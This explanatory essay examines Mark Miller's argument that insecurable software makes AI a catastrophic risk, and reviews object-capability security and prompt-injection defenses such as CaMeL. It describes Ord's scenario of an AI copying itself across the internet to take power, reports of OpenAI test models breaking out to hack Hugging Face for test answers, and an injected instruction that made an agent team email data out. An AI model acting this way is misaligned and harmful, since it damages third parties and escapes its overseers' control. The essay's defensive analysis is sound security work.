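# Mark S. Miller on computer security as an AI risk and defense priority

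## Who Mark Miller is and how programs get permission to act

Mark S. Miller is a computer scientist who argues that repairs cannot secure the software that civilization now runs on, because the weakness lies in how it gives programs permission to act. He thinks this gives advanced AI, or people using AI, a readily available way to cause a catastrophe. He proposes rebuilding on object capabilities, a design in which each part of a program can use only what another part has passed to it.

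Miller came to security through an interest in how strangers cooperate. In the 1980s he and Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, worked on "agoric" computing, in which programs trade with one another as firms do in a market. They published their papers on it in 1988. Programs that trade need protection from each other, and Miller has tried to provide it in much of his later work. From 1996 he led the design of E, a programming language for software spread across machines whose owners have no reason to trust one another. Electric Communities, the company behind E, was building a virtual world. When its business plans changed, its board released the language as open source. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), his doctoral thesis at Johns Hopkins University, sets out the theory behind E and describes CapDesk, a virus-resistant desktop by his colleague Marc Stiegler.

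In 2007 Miller joined the committee that sets the standard for JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, and he has since worked on ways to run untrusted JavaScript safely. Agoric's profile, *Mark S. Miller*, lists him as the company's chief scientist, a former Google research scientist and a senior fellow of the Foresight Institute. Agoric builds software for smart contracts, which are agreements that programs carry out. Foresight is a California nonprofit that studies the promise and dangers of new technologies.

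Miller makes his argument about AI mainly in two works written with Christine Peterson, who co-founded the Foresight Institute, and Allison Duettmann, who later became its president. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017) treats computer security as a precondition for safety from artificial general intelligence, by which the three meant AI that exceeds people at every intellectual task. *Gaming the Future*, a book they put online in 2022, makes the security case more fully in its chapter on digital defense. Miller speaks alone in the Foresight Institute's *Fireside chat with Mark Miller @ Vision Weekend US 2024* (2025). He credits Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with provoking the collaboration, though he disliked its plan of loading a single all-powerful AI with the right goals.

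### Two ways to grant permission

Suppose a program sorts a list of names by calling a routine that somebody else wrote. On a typical desktop or server, that routine runs under your account. The operating system keeps an access control list (ACL) for each file, which lists the accounts that may read or change it. When a program tries to delete a file, the system checks whether the program's account is on the list, but not what the program is for. A sorting routine with a bad bug or a malicious author can therefore delete every file you own without breaking any rules. *Gaming the Future* uses this example because running programs this way is normal practice.

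The alternative is to pass the routine the array it should sort and nothing else. The routine receives a capability, which is an unforgeable reference that both names the array and permits its use. It can still sort badly, scramble the array or crash, but it cannot touch your files, because it holds no reference to any file and has no way to turn a file name into one. The chapter compares this to giving a courier a parcel, accepting that it may go missing, without also handing over your house keys.

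*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates the point with the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game. On the operating systems of the day, it could also search your email and sell what it found without breaking any of the system's rules. The same problem arises with AI assistants. Krebs on Security (2026) relays the account of Meta's director of AI safety, whose AI assistant, OpenClaw, suddenly began mass-deleting her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Whatever she had told it to do, the assistant had the power to delete all her mail. It would not have had that power if it had been given only a capability to read messages and draft replies.

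Phones are a partial exception. Android and iOS isolate each app from the others, so a game cannot simply read your mail, but the code libraries inside an app still share all of that app's rights.

### Least authority

Miller wants systems to follow the principle of least authority (POLA), under which a program gets only the authority its present task needs. Authority means everything the program can cause to happen, directly or through other programs, so it is broader than permission. In Miller's example, Bob's program has no permission to write to a password file, but Alice's program does, and it writes whatever text Bob's program sends it. Bob's program therefore has authority over the file, which an administrator who looks only at permissions will miss.

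How much authority a task needs turns out to depend on how the user points at things. In his thesis Miller compares two Unix commands that copy the contents of one file into another:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes the copying program two strings of text. The program has to find and open the files itself, so it must already be able to open any file you might name. Even the least authority that can do this job covers your whole file system.
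- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same effect by another route. The shell, the program that reads your typed commands, opens the two files and passes `cat` direct access to them. All `cat` needs is the right to read the first file and write the second.

Unix runs both programs with all your rights, but only `cp` needs them. I find this the clearest example in Miller's writing, because the safer command is no harder to use than the dangerous one.

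An administrator who sets permissions in advance also has to guess everything a program might ever need, and ends up letting it do either too much or too little. This guesswork is unnecessary when the request itself carries the permission, as it does with `cat`.

### How a program comes to hold a capability

In an object-capability system, programs can affect the world only through references they hold and can pass on. The idea is older than Miller's career: Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) puts its probable root in a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. Miller's thesis reduces the ways of getting a reference to four. Take Bob and Carol as two objects, meaning pieces of running software with their own code and data. Bob can hold a reference to Carol only if one of these is true:

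- Bob already had it when the system started.
- Bob created Carol.
- Alice, who already had a reference to Carol, created Bob and built the reference in.
- Alice, who already had references to both, sent Bob a message with the reference to Carol inside.

Miller summarizes this as "only connectivity begets connectivity." If no reference links two groups of objects, and no third party has references into both, they can never come into contact. If a single object bridges them, everything that passes between them depends on that object's code. An engineer can therefore set an upper bound on what an untrusted program could ever do by tracing which objects hold references to which others, without knowing how the program works inside.

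The reasoning fails if a program can make up a reference. A C++ program can do this by turning any number into a memory address and using whatever is stored there. Memory-safe languages such as Java prevent this because they have no operation that converts a number into a reference. Java still falls short of Miller's standard because its objects can influence each other through shared global variables that can be changed, without any reference passing between them. In a capability operating system, the kernel, the core program that controls the machine, stops programs from making up references. It keeps a table of the references each program holds, and the program can refer to an entry only by its position, so citing a position the kernel hasn't filled has no effect.

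No kernel can protect a reference that crosses a network. E represents each such reference partly by a random number too long to guess, and reveals that number only after the machine at the other end has cryptographically proved its identity. This protection is weaker than a kernel's because it depends on cryptographic assumptions and anyone who steals the number can use it.

### The confused deputy

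Excess authority is one danger of ACLs. Computer scientist Norm Hardy described another, the "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its rights on the outsider's behalf. Foresight Institute's *Norm Hardy Prize Winners 2025* credits him with identifying the problem.

Hardy's 1988 case involved a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

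Reducing the compiler's rights would not have fully solved the problem, because it legitimately needed to write both to its own files and to its users' files. A file name does not indicate whose rights should apply to it. With capabilities, the user would have had to pass the compiler a writable reference to the output file. The user had no such reference to the billing file, and so could not have directed the compiler to write to it. This is why Miller insists that a single reference should both name a thing and permit its use.

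### Preventing harm and responding to it

Miller and his co-authors do not want to abolish identity checks. Their chapter describes capabilities as good at preventing harm and weaker at dealing with it afterwards, and identity-based control as the reverse. A capability works for whoever holds it, like a key, which keeps the grant narrow but leaves no record of who used it. After something has gone wrong, people need to know who was responsible so that they can stop dealing with the culprit and warn others. Miller and his co-authors object that mainstream systems use identity for prevention, which it does badly. They also point to a design called Horton, which adds a record of responsibility to a network of capabilities.

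Miller uses a pattern that David Redell published in 1974 to answer the common objection that nobody can take a capability back once it is out. Alice gives Bob a small forwarding object that relays his messages to Carol, instead of giving him her own reference to Carol. She keeps a switch that stops the forwarder, which she can flip when she wants to end Bob's access. This works if Alice planned for it and Carol does not give Bob a direct reference to herself in the meantime. To cover the case where Carol does, the thesis offers a more elaborate version that wraps every reference passing in either direction.

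The forwarder does complicate an investigation. The thesis discusses a 1984 proposal to give a security officer a list of everyone with permission to use a given resource. Bob would not appear on Carol's list, because his only permission is to use the forwarder. Miller takes this as proof that permissions are the wrong thing to count. It also helps explain why it is hard to tell who could have used a resource in a capability system. This is easier with ACLs, but the result is less reliable than it seems, because ACLs also miss anyone who acts through a willing intermediary.

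### Why "insecurable"

An insecure system can be repaired, but Miller and his co-authors call mainstream software "insecurable" because they think its basic design would defeat the repairs. Miller and Shapiro had given the reason years earlier when they wrote that the flaws letting Solitaire read your mail "are not bugs in the usual sense," since each operating system is working as its designers specified. Even if Windows had no bugs, the game could still read the mail. Applications do have bugs, and more of them as their code grows. An attacker who exploits one bug in one application can reach everything that application's user can.

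The word applies to the installed software, not to computers in general. In the 2024 talk, Miller said that many people, including security professionals, believe that nobody can build secure systems and that the best anyone can do is manage the insecurity. He called this "demonstrably wrong" and cited seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a formal proof of correctness. Peterson and colleagues went further, writing that most of the necessary techniques date from the 1960s and 1970s and would be adequate if society could somehow rebuild its computing from scratch.

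The word "insecurable" is slightly too strong if taken literally. Unix already contains the safer mechanism, which `cat` uses, and Miller and Shapiro themselves wrote that capability systems differ from ordinary ones more by removing the `cp` style than by adding to the `cat` style. On their account, nobody can secure an ordinary system while keeping the rule that a program runs with all the rights of its user. Much existing software, including `cp`, depends on that rule and would stop working without it.

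## Why Miller thinks insecure software could turn AI into a catastrophe

Anyone who accepts that the software behind power grids, banks and governments is this weak has to explain why those systems still work. Miller and his co-authors take up the question in their chapter on digital defense, and their answer is the core of their argument about AI. It has four premises:

1. Vital systems run on insecurable software, so a capable attacker can always find a way in.
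2. Once an attack works, each further victim costs the attacker almost nothing.
3. Two things have held back a coordinated attack on many systems at once. Finding flaws and writing malware takes skilled people, who are scarce, and the states that employ enough of them have chosen not to attack on that scale.
4. Automation removes the scarcity.

Miller and his coauthors conclude that a catastrophe does not require superintelligence. They define an "AI Threshold" as the point where AI has "adequate capacity to destroy human civilization," and in 2022 they said AI had already crossed it.

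The definition and the evidence don't quite match. If the premises hold, software can attack a great many systems without waiting for human experts. To get from there to the end of civilization, the argument needs a fifth premise. This premise is the weakest part of the case, and Miller and his co-authors mostly assume it.

### People using AI, and AI acting for itself

With AI, ordinary attackers could do what only the best-equipped governments can do now. Peterson and colleagues point to Stuxnet, which was among the most sophisticated malware ever written. Once others worked out how it operated, they reused it in attacks they could not have invented. The 2022 chapter predicts that automated attack tools will spread the same way, from experts to "script kiddies," amateurs who run other people's code.

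To describe how an AI could cause harm on its own, Miller and his co-authors borrow a scenario from the philosopher Toby Ord. An AI system gets onto the internet and hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, so that nobody can shut it down. It takes over millions more machines for their computing power and empties the bank accounts it finds through them. It uses the money, along with blackmail and propaganda, to get people to work for it. By then it is as powerful as a rich criminal underworld and much harder to eliminate. Ord describes this as a path to an AI takeover. The scenario interests Miller and his co-authors because no step needs superhuman ability, since human criminals can already do each one.

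That is a fair reading of the steps, but the passage they quote goes only as far as the power of a criminal underworld, and civilization has survived those. An escaped AI would also need servers with specialized chips, because the most capable models are too large to run on most home computers. It could steal time on those servers or rent it with stolen money, but it could not run on a million neglected laptops as an ordinary virus can.

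Peterson and colleagues claim that a world safe from AGI must already be safe from cyberattack. One reason is that an AGI could carry out any cyberattack that people can, so defenses that fail against people will fail against it too. They also argue that even if the first AGI is confined to a box it cannot leave, knowledge of how to build AGIs will spread, and somebody will eventually build another and release it. The only limits on that AGI will be the rules that other systems enforce, and those rules are no more reliable than the computers they run on.

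Security is therefore necessary for AI safety but not sufficient. An attacker can still talk an authorized person into misusing a system. Security also doesn't solve other problems, some of which Peterson and colleagues raise. For example, they ask how people will live once machines outcompete them at all work, and propose giving everyone a share of the unclaimed resources in space.

### What has held attackers back

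Successful malware can use its victims' own machines to spread, so reaching more victims takes the attacker little extra effort, whereas a burglar has to visit every house. This is most true when the victims run the same software. An attack on a whole society would have to exploit different flaws in many different systems, which is why Miller and his co-authors think human attention has limited such attacks.

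The SolarWinds attack of 2020 shows both effects. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence slipped malicious code into an update of the company's network-management software. Miller and his co-authors overstate the attack's reach when they write that the code went into the networks of 30,000 companies. About 33,000 customers used the product, but SolarWinds told regulators that fewer than 18,000 had installed the tainted update. The White House later said the hackers had gone on to compromise about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

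The corrected figures support the argument better than the original figure does. Reaching thousands of networks took the hackers little more effort than reaching one, but they needed people to work through each network, and they followed up on fewer than one in a hundred. A shortage of staff may not fully explain this, since spies are selective about their targets.

As proof that software can do this work, Miller and his co-authors cite the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which machines found and exploited flaws without human help. They date it to 2018, but DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final in August 2016. More importantly, the contest was weak evidence, because the machines attacked programs written for the event, on a stripped-down operating system built for it. In 2022 the fourth premise was still largely a forecast.

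The claim that states hold back by choice is plausible. Deterrence probably explains much of their restraint, since a government that cuts off another country's electricity can expect retaliation. Miller could still be right, because deterrence may not work on whoever gets the tools next. It does little against a group that has no territory or wants a collapse, and nobody knows whether it would work on an AI with copies in many places.

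Criminals also have a reason for restraint, since ransomware pays only while the victims have money and a working bank. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but thinks it is unlikely to fundamentally change their goals. If that is right, cheap attack tools will mostly bring more crime and spying. But Miller's argument requires only one capable attacker to be an exception, and a forecast about typical attackers can't rule that out.

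### Would a successful attack bring down civilization?

The worst case in both works is the US electric grid. Miller and his co-authors cite an estimate from the insurance market Lloyd's of up to $1 trillion in damage. They add that repairs could take months or years, and that a disaster that reduced the number of people civilization can support would cause mass starvation. A trillion dollars was between 5 and 6 percent of annual American output when Lloyd's published the figure in 2015. That loss would be terrible but far short of collapse, and Miller and his co-authors do not estimate deaths.

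Lasting physical damage has also been hard to cause. In December 2015 attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but crews restored it within hours by working the switches by hand. In the spring of 2025 pro-Russian hackers tried and failed to disable a thermal power plant in western Sweden, according to *SEC536*, from the security training organization SANS Institute. Companies can recover from heavy data losses too. After the NotPetya malware hit the shipping company Maersk in 2017, its staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in about ten days.

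But these recoveries all took place in a world that was otherwise working. Maersk could buy computers, fly people around and pay them. Miller and his co-authors call ransomware the best we can hope for, because it hits victims separately and each has a chance to replace its weak systems while everything else still runs. If an attack took out power, phones, payments and fuel deliveries across a continent at once, repair crews would need the services they were trying to restore. Nobody has seen an attack like that, so past recoveries are weak evidence about it.

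The argument therefore depends on how many separate systems an attacker would have to break and how long they would have to stay broken. Miller and his co-authors do not estimate either. Widespread vulnerability makes a very damaging attack likely enough to prepare for, but does not by itself imply that civilization would fall.

### The 2017 forecast and the attacks of 2026

In 2017 governments were stockpiling "zero-days," flaws that a program's makers don't know about. Peterson and colleagues imagined something worse, attack software that would find new flaws by itself while in contact with its target. They thought it would probably arrive before AGI and that entrenched systems were "not going to survive" it.

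Such software now exists. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave access only to selected organizations. The British government's AI Security Institute tested it on a simulated company network where a full takeover required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. The institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and that no earlier model had succeeded. It failed on a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems along the way. The institute later reported that a newer version of Mythos completed the second simulation in three of ten attempts.

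Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. It put Mythos about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organizations disclosed serious vulnerabilities at more than three times their 2025 rate, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The benchmark result matters more for Miller's argument, because writing a working attack was a large part of the scarce human skill.

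The closest match to the forecast came in July. OpenAI (2026) was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. It ran the test in an isolated environment, with the models' usual refusals reduced. The models got onto the internet, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took the test answers from its production database. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the break-in required at least three previously unknown flaws across the two companies' systems.

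In this incident, an AI found new flaws in live systems and attacked a third party on its own initiative, so it bears on both Ord's scenario and the 2017 forecast. All the evidence OpenAI found suggests the models were fixated on solving the test, a much narrower goal than the one in Ord's story. The defenses also worked better than Peterson and colleagues would have expected. Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI's staff noticed the activity separately, and OpenAI then deactivated the prototype. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, and that most of the summer's cases involved only basic techniques.

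By December the tests had become harder and the models better. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. At that price, attacking a million networks would cost $50 million, which many governments could afford. Real attacks would probably cost more, because the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

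Attacks outside the laboratory have been milder. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a spying campaign, reported by Anthropic in the fall of 2025, in which AI did almost all the work. It also mentions reports that suspected Chinese actors used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country in August 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though the agency says none of the weaknesses involved were new. Earlier in November, the agency's head, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) notes in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not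 yet seen attackers exploit correspondingly more of them.

Peterson and colleagues were right that attack software that finds flaws on its own would come before AGI as they define it. They have so far been wrong about its effects, since the entrenched systems are still running. One reason may be that the companies with the best models restrict who can use them for hacking. In July Epoch AI judged that the strongest models had mainly helped defenders, probably because of those restrictions, and expected many more serious attacks if the same abilities became widely available. The fourth premise is now much stronger than it was in 2022. The third still partly holds, because access to the best tools is now scarce, as human skill used to be.

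### Striking first

Powerful attack tools could also lead to a conflict that nobody wants. Peterson and colleagues describe this danger, which they call a Hobbesian trap, for advanced nanotechnology. If two rivals both see a decisive weapon coming, each has reason to fear that the other will finish first and use it, and so has reason to strike before that happens. Peterson and colleagues write, "We see no simple answer to this challenge."

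The same reasoning applies to AGI. A government that believes a rival is months away from gaining permanent dominance through AI might try to wreck the rival's data centers, and a cyberattack would be quicker and easier to deny than a missile. That belief could lead to catastrophe even if the AGI never existed.

This makes the third premise less reassuring. States have held back while they had more to lose than to gain from a large attack, and that calculation changes if they think they will lose everything by waiting. Even imperfect security improvements would help, because an attacker who doubts that a strike will work has less reason to launch it. But they would not remove the fear, and a sufficiently frightened government could still use missiles.

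### The electric grid or an international ban

Peterson and colleagues call capability-based upgrades to electric-grid software "by far the most urgent" of their recommendations. The grid is a sensible place to start because almost everything else depends on it. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

It is less clear whether new software should be the first purchase. Attackers mostly get in through weaknesses that defenders already know how to fix, so ordinary patching would stop many of them now. Spare transformers and crews trained to run the grid by hand would shorten a months-long blackout, whatever its cause. Miller and his co-authors think conventional security manages the danger without removing it, and the July break-in supports them to the extent that it relied on unknown flaws. But they give no cost or timetable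 for the upgrades, so it is hard to say how much to spend on those first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, instead prioritizes an international treaty that bans anyone from building superintelligence. He and Miller argued about it for four hours in the Foresight Institute's *ASI Risks*, with Peterson as moderator. According to the summary reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, Miller replied that such a pause would make a "singleton", or single dominant superintelligence, more likely, and he considers that the greatest danger. A ban could have that effect if it stopped the open competitors while a secret government project continued.

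They start by discussing engineered plagues and cybersecurity as dangers, and return to computer security about two and a half hours in, when they discuss the security proofs for the seL4 kernel. They also cover Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips that can let a program alter data it has no permission to access. Rowhammer is a problem for anyone who relies on proofs about software, because the fault is in the hardware.

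Yudkowsky and Miller draw different conclusions from a shared premise. Peterson and colleagues quote and agree with Yudkowsky's view that building even a limited AI with the right goals would be "insanely difficult." Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should build one. Peterson and colleagues want many AIs with different owners and purposes, each limiting what the others can do. This requires secure computers, because software will enforce those limits. Secure computers would not guarantee that the AIs keep including people, though. A group of superintelligences could respect every access rule and still deal only with one another. Miller and Yudkowsky discuss how such coalitions might form, and whether they would leave humans out, for much of the middle of their conversation.

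Timing is also a problem for Miller's side. In 2017 he and his co-authors accepted that AGI was more likely to arrive suddenly than gradually. If so, the first AGI may have no rivals to restrain it, and the secure systems would have to be in place before it appears. An effective ban would give people more time to build them, but it would need monitoring that rival governments could trust, and Peterson and colleagues argue that such monitoring depends on secure software.

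## How capability design limits the damage an attacker or AI agent can do

Some programs will always have flaws, and AI is getting better at finding them, so it matters how much an attacker gains from each one. Miller and his co-authors represent this as an access matrix, a grid with a row for each program and a column for each resource, such as a file, a bank account or a network connection. They mark a cell if that program could damage that resource. The risk in a marked cell is the chance that the program is malicious or has a flaw that lets an attacker take it over, multiplied by the damage it could then do. Miller calls the sum over all the cells the attack surface. He and his co-authors expect automated attackers to find every exploitable flaw eventually, so they assume that every such flaw will be exploited.

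In an invented example, an office has 10 programs and 10 resources. Each program has a 0.1 chance of failing, and a failed program does 1 unit of damage to every resource it can reach.

- If every program can reach every resource, the risk is 100 × 0.1 × 1 = 10 units.
- If the office limits each program to the 2 resources it needs, only 20 cells remain and the risk falls to 2 units.
- If code review then halves the chance of failure, the risk falls to 1 unit.

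The reductions in risk multiply because least authority empties cells, while review, testing and formal proof make failure less likely in the cells that remain. The sum overstates the danger somewhat because it counts a file twice if two programs could each destroy it. If the office can lose each resource only once and the programs fail independently, the expected loss starts at about 6.5 units and still ends at about 1.

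### Repeating the cuts at every level

Software consists of parts within parts, and Miller and his co-authors want to limit authority at each level, from functions, classes and modules to processes, machines and services. Suppose an operating system confines a mail program so that it can reach only your mail and the network. A flaw in the program's spell checker still exposes all your mail, because the spell checker has the whole program's rights. If the mail program gives the spell checker access only to the text of the current draft, the same flaw exposes only that draft.

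Miller and his co-authors illustrate the effect with a fractal. It starts as a square, and each round divides every remaining square into nine smaller ones and removes the middle one. After n rounds, (8/9)^n of the original area remains, which is about 49% after 6 rounds and 9% after 20. The fractal is only a picture of "quantities that we have no idea how to quantify." They list six levels, so removing a ninth of the risk at each would leave about half. Removing more risk at each level would help more than adding levels, since removing half at each of the six would leave less than 2%.

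Old software limits how much capability design can help. Miller and his co-authors accept that nobody will replace it all, so they propose running it in confinement, inside a box that imitates the environment it expects but connects it only to the resources it has been given. Several systems already do something like this. Capsicum, for example, adds a restricted mode to Unix in which a program can use files that another program has opened and passed to it, but cannot open others by name. CHERI builds support for capabilities into the processor.

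A confined accounting program cannot read your mail, but it can still ruin the accounts you keep in it. The program still follows its old rules internally, so confinement does not subdivide the program itself. This is a serious weakness for the electric grid, which Peterson and colleagues want to upgrade first. If an old program opens and closes the breakers, confining it does not prevent the damage to fear most.

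Miller and his co-authors use CapDesk, Marc Stiegler's virus-resistant desktop, as their historical example. An application on CapDesk starts with no access to your files. When you pick a file in a dialog box, the desktop passes the application a capability to that file, so choosing the file also grants permission. The DarpaBrowser was a web browser that ran on CapDesk. Its builders set out to make it safe even if an enemy had written the component that draws web pages, so the browser gave that component access to little more than the current page and a space to draw it in.

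Miller and his co-authors map the DarpaBrowser's risk at several levels of detail. Each finer level shows less risk, except in some parts that remain fully exposed, most of which are old software. Even with this design, the implementation had flaws that a malicious page-drawing component could have exploited. David Wagner and Dean Tribble found them when they reviewed the browser in 2002, though they thought the general approach was promising.

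### When many systems fail together

Expected damage is an odd measure for Miller's argument about AI, which concerns the case where everything fails at once. After both improvements, the invented office has an expected loss of 1 unit whether its ten programs fail independently or all fail because of one flaw in a library they share. But the chance that all ten fail together is about one in ten trillion if they fail independently, and one in twenty if they share the flaw.

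Capability design improves the worst case. If all ten programs fail, they can do 20 units of damage instead of 100. To do more, an attacker has to break through another boundary, which usually requires another flaw.

But if millions of machines relied on the same kernel or hardened language to enforce these boundaries, a single mistake in it could restore all the access the boundaries had blocked, on every machine. This is why Miller strongly emphasizes proving foundations correct, as with seL4. A smaller attack surface makes a catastrophe less likely only if the remaining failures are reasonably independent, and the matrix does not measure that.

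### Hardened JavaScript

Miller has done much of his practical work on this problem in JavaScript, where programs routinely include hundreds of pieces of code written by strangers. In ordinary JavaScript, any piece can change how built-in functions behave for all the others. Agoric's *Hardened JavaScript* gives the example of a function that checks whether a new password is on a list of old ones. A malicious library can replace the built-in list search with its own version, which sends each password to a thief and reports that the password is new.

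Hardened JavaScript adds three tools to the language:

- **Lockdown** freezes the built-in objects, so nobody can replace the list search.
- **Harden** does the same for objects that programmers make themselves. A programmer hardens an object before passing it to code they don't trust, and that code can then use the object but not alter its methods.
- **Compartments** run code with its own set of global names. By default these include basic tools such as lists, but no way to reach the network, so a text-formatting library can't send anything anywhere unless someone gives it the means.

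In ordinary programming, holding a reference to an object lets you use it. If code has no other way to reach the object, that reference can serve as a capability. Agoric's documentation illustrates this with a counter for the number of people in a room. The entrance guard gets only the function that adds one, and the exit guard gets only the function that subtracts one.

Endo, an open-source project, builds on these tools to protect programs against malicious updates to the libraries they use. A companion tool, LavaMoat, drafts a policy based on the access each library appears to need. People can review the policy before Endo enforces it. An attacker who hacked a library would then have only the access the policy grants it, which would be little for a date-formatting library but would include the network for a networking library.

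Miller contributed much to this work, alongside others. On the JavaScript standards committee, he championed features that hardening depends on, including the ability to freeze objects. He also co-wrote Caja, an earlier Google system for running untrusted JavaScript, and co-developed the hardened version of JavaScript that Endo uses.

### An agent that starts with one document

In April 2026, the Decentralized Cooperation Foundation, which backs Endo, and a team led by the JavaScript developer Kris Kowal demonstrated the Endo Familiar, a prototype for AI agents. The agent in the demonstration starts with one document. It can't look for others because it holds no references to them. It then receives one directory and writes code that creates a read-only version of it.

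A read-only version is a new object that forwards read requests and has no method for writing. The agent could give it to a second agent, which could then read the directory but not change it. No administrator has to foresee this arrangement or create an account for the second agent. If the agent's code is wrong, the mistake can affect only what the agent could already access. The user would still need to check the code before relying on it to protect the directory, since the agent might have left a way to write.

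Capability limits do not prevent every leak. An agent allowed to read your email and send messages can forward your secrets to a stranger without exceeding its authority, and the stranger can ask it to do so in an email.

### CaMeL and its successors

Hiding instructions in material that an agent will read is called prompt injection. It turns the agent into a confused deputy. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) tries to prevent it by separating the instructions from the data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

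1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted material. It writes a short program, for example to find the meeting notes, extract Bob's address from them and send him a summary.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the notes and returns the address. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the notes can make it return a wrong address but cannot add a step to the program.
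3. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each action, it checks the tags against a security policy, which can block a message to an address from an untrusted source.

CaMeL's developers call these tags capabilities, but the tags are labels on data, not the unforgeable references that Miller means by the word. Miller's design limits what an agent can reach, while CaMeL limits what outside data can make the agent do, so the two complement each other.

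CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, chat and travel tasks, and reported that it completed 77% of them, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Other studies found a much larger drop in completed tasks. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 open models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% without it, partly because the models often wrote programs that would not run. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 with slightly weaker security.

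Stronger models lose less of their ability to complete ordinary tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) split AgentDojo's tasks among teams of agents and measured how many ordinary tasks each team completed. The last column of the table shows the results for their own extension, multi-CaMeL.

| Model | No defense | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
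| Claude Fable 5, excluding refusals | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The figures for Fable 5 rest on only 45 tasks, because the model refused the other 52. More importantly, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any security policies, so they measured how much protecting the program reduces task success, but not the effect of checking the data. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning the policies on halved CaMeL's success on the banking tasks. Full protection may therefore reduce the best models' success more than the table suggests.

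The security benefit is also hard to measure on the best models. Without any defense, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero does not mean GPT-5.5 is immune, since attackers who adapt to their target have beaten every frontier model in a large public test. CaMeL's advantage is that its protection does not depend on the model recognizing an attack.

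CaMeL's protection does not automatically extend to a team of agents, however. In one experiment, CaMeL protected each agent individually. A user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the researchers hid an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never obeyed the instruction, but it pasted the summary into its order to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole text as coming from its user and sent the email.

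This is a warning for Miller's plan to repeat the same protection at every level, because what passes between the parts matters as much as how well each part is isolated. Multi-CaMeL passes the instruction and the data separately, so the receiving agent's planner never reads the data. No attack succeeded against it.

Garby and colleagues try to fix a different weakness in CaMeL, which tags a changed variable only if the change happens. A program can therefore leak whether a bank balance exceeds some threshold by leaving a variable unchanged. They built a language for agents with machine-checked proofs about how information flows through it. Programmers can still make exceptions, but they have to write each one explicitly, where a reviewer can find it. Their agent resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks and was about as useful on the banking tasks as CaMeL with its policies off.

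CapLite uses ordinary code instead of the model to make all security decisions. The code allows an action only if the user's request states the details that determine whom or what it affects, such as the recipient and the amount. This resembles how `cat` gets its files, because naming the recipient also permits the message. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, but CapLite completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks.

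### What an agent can still do with what it holds

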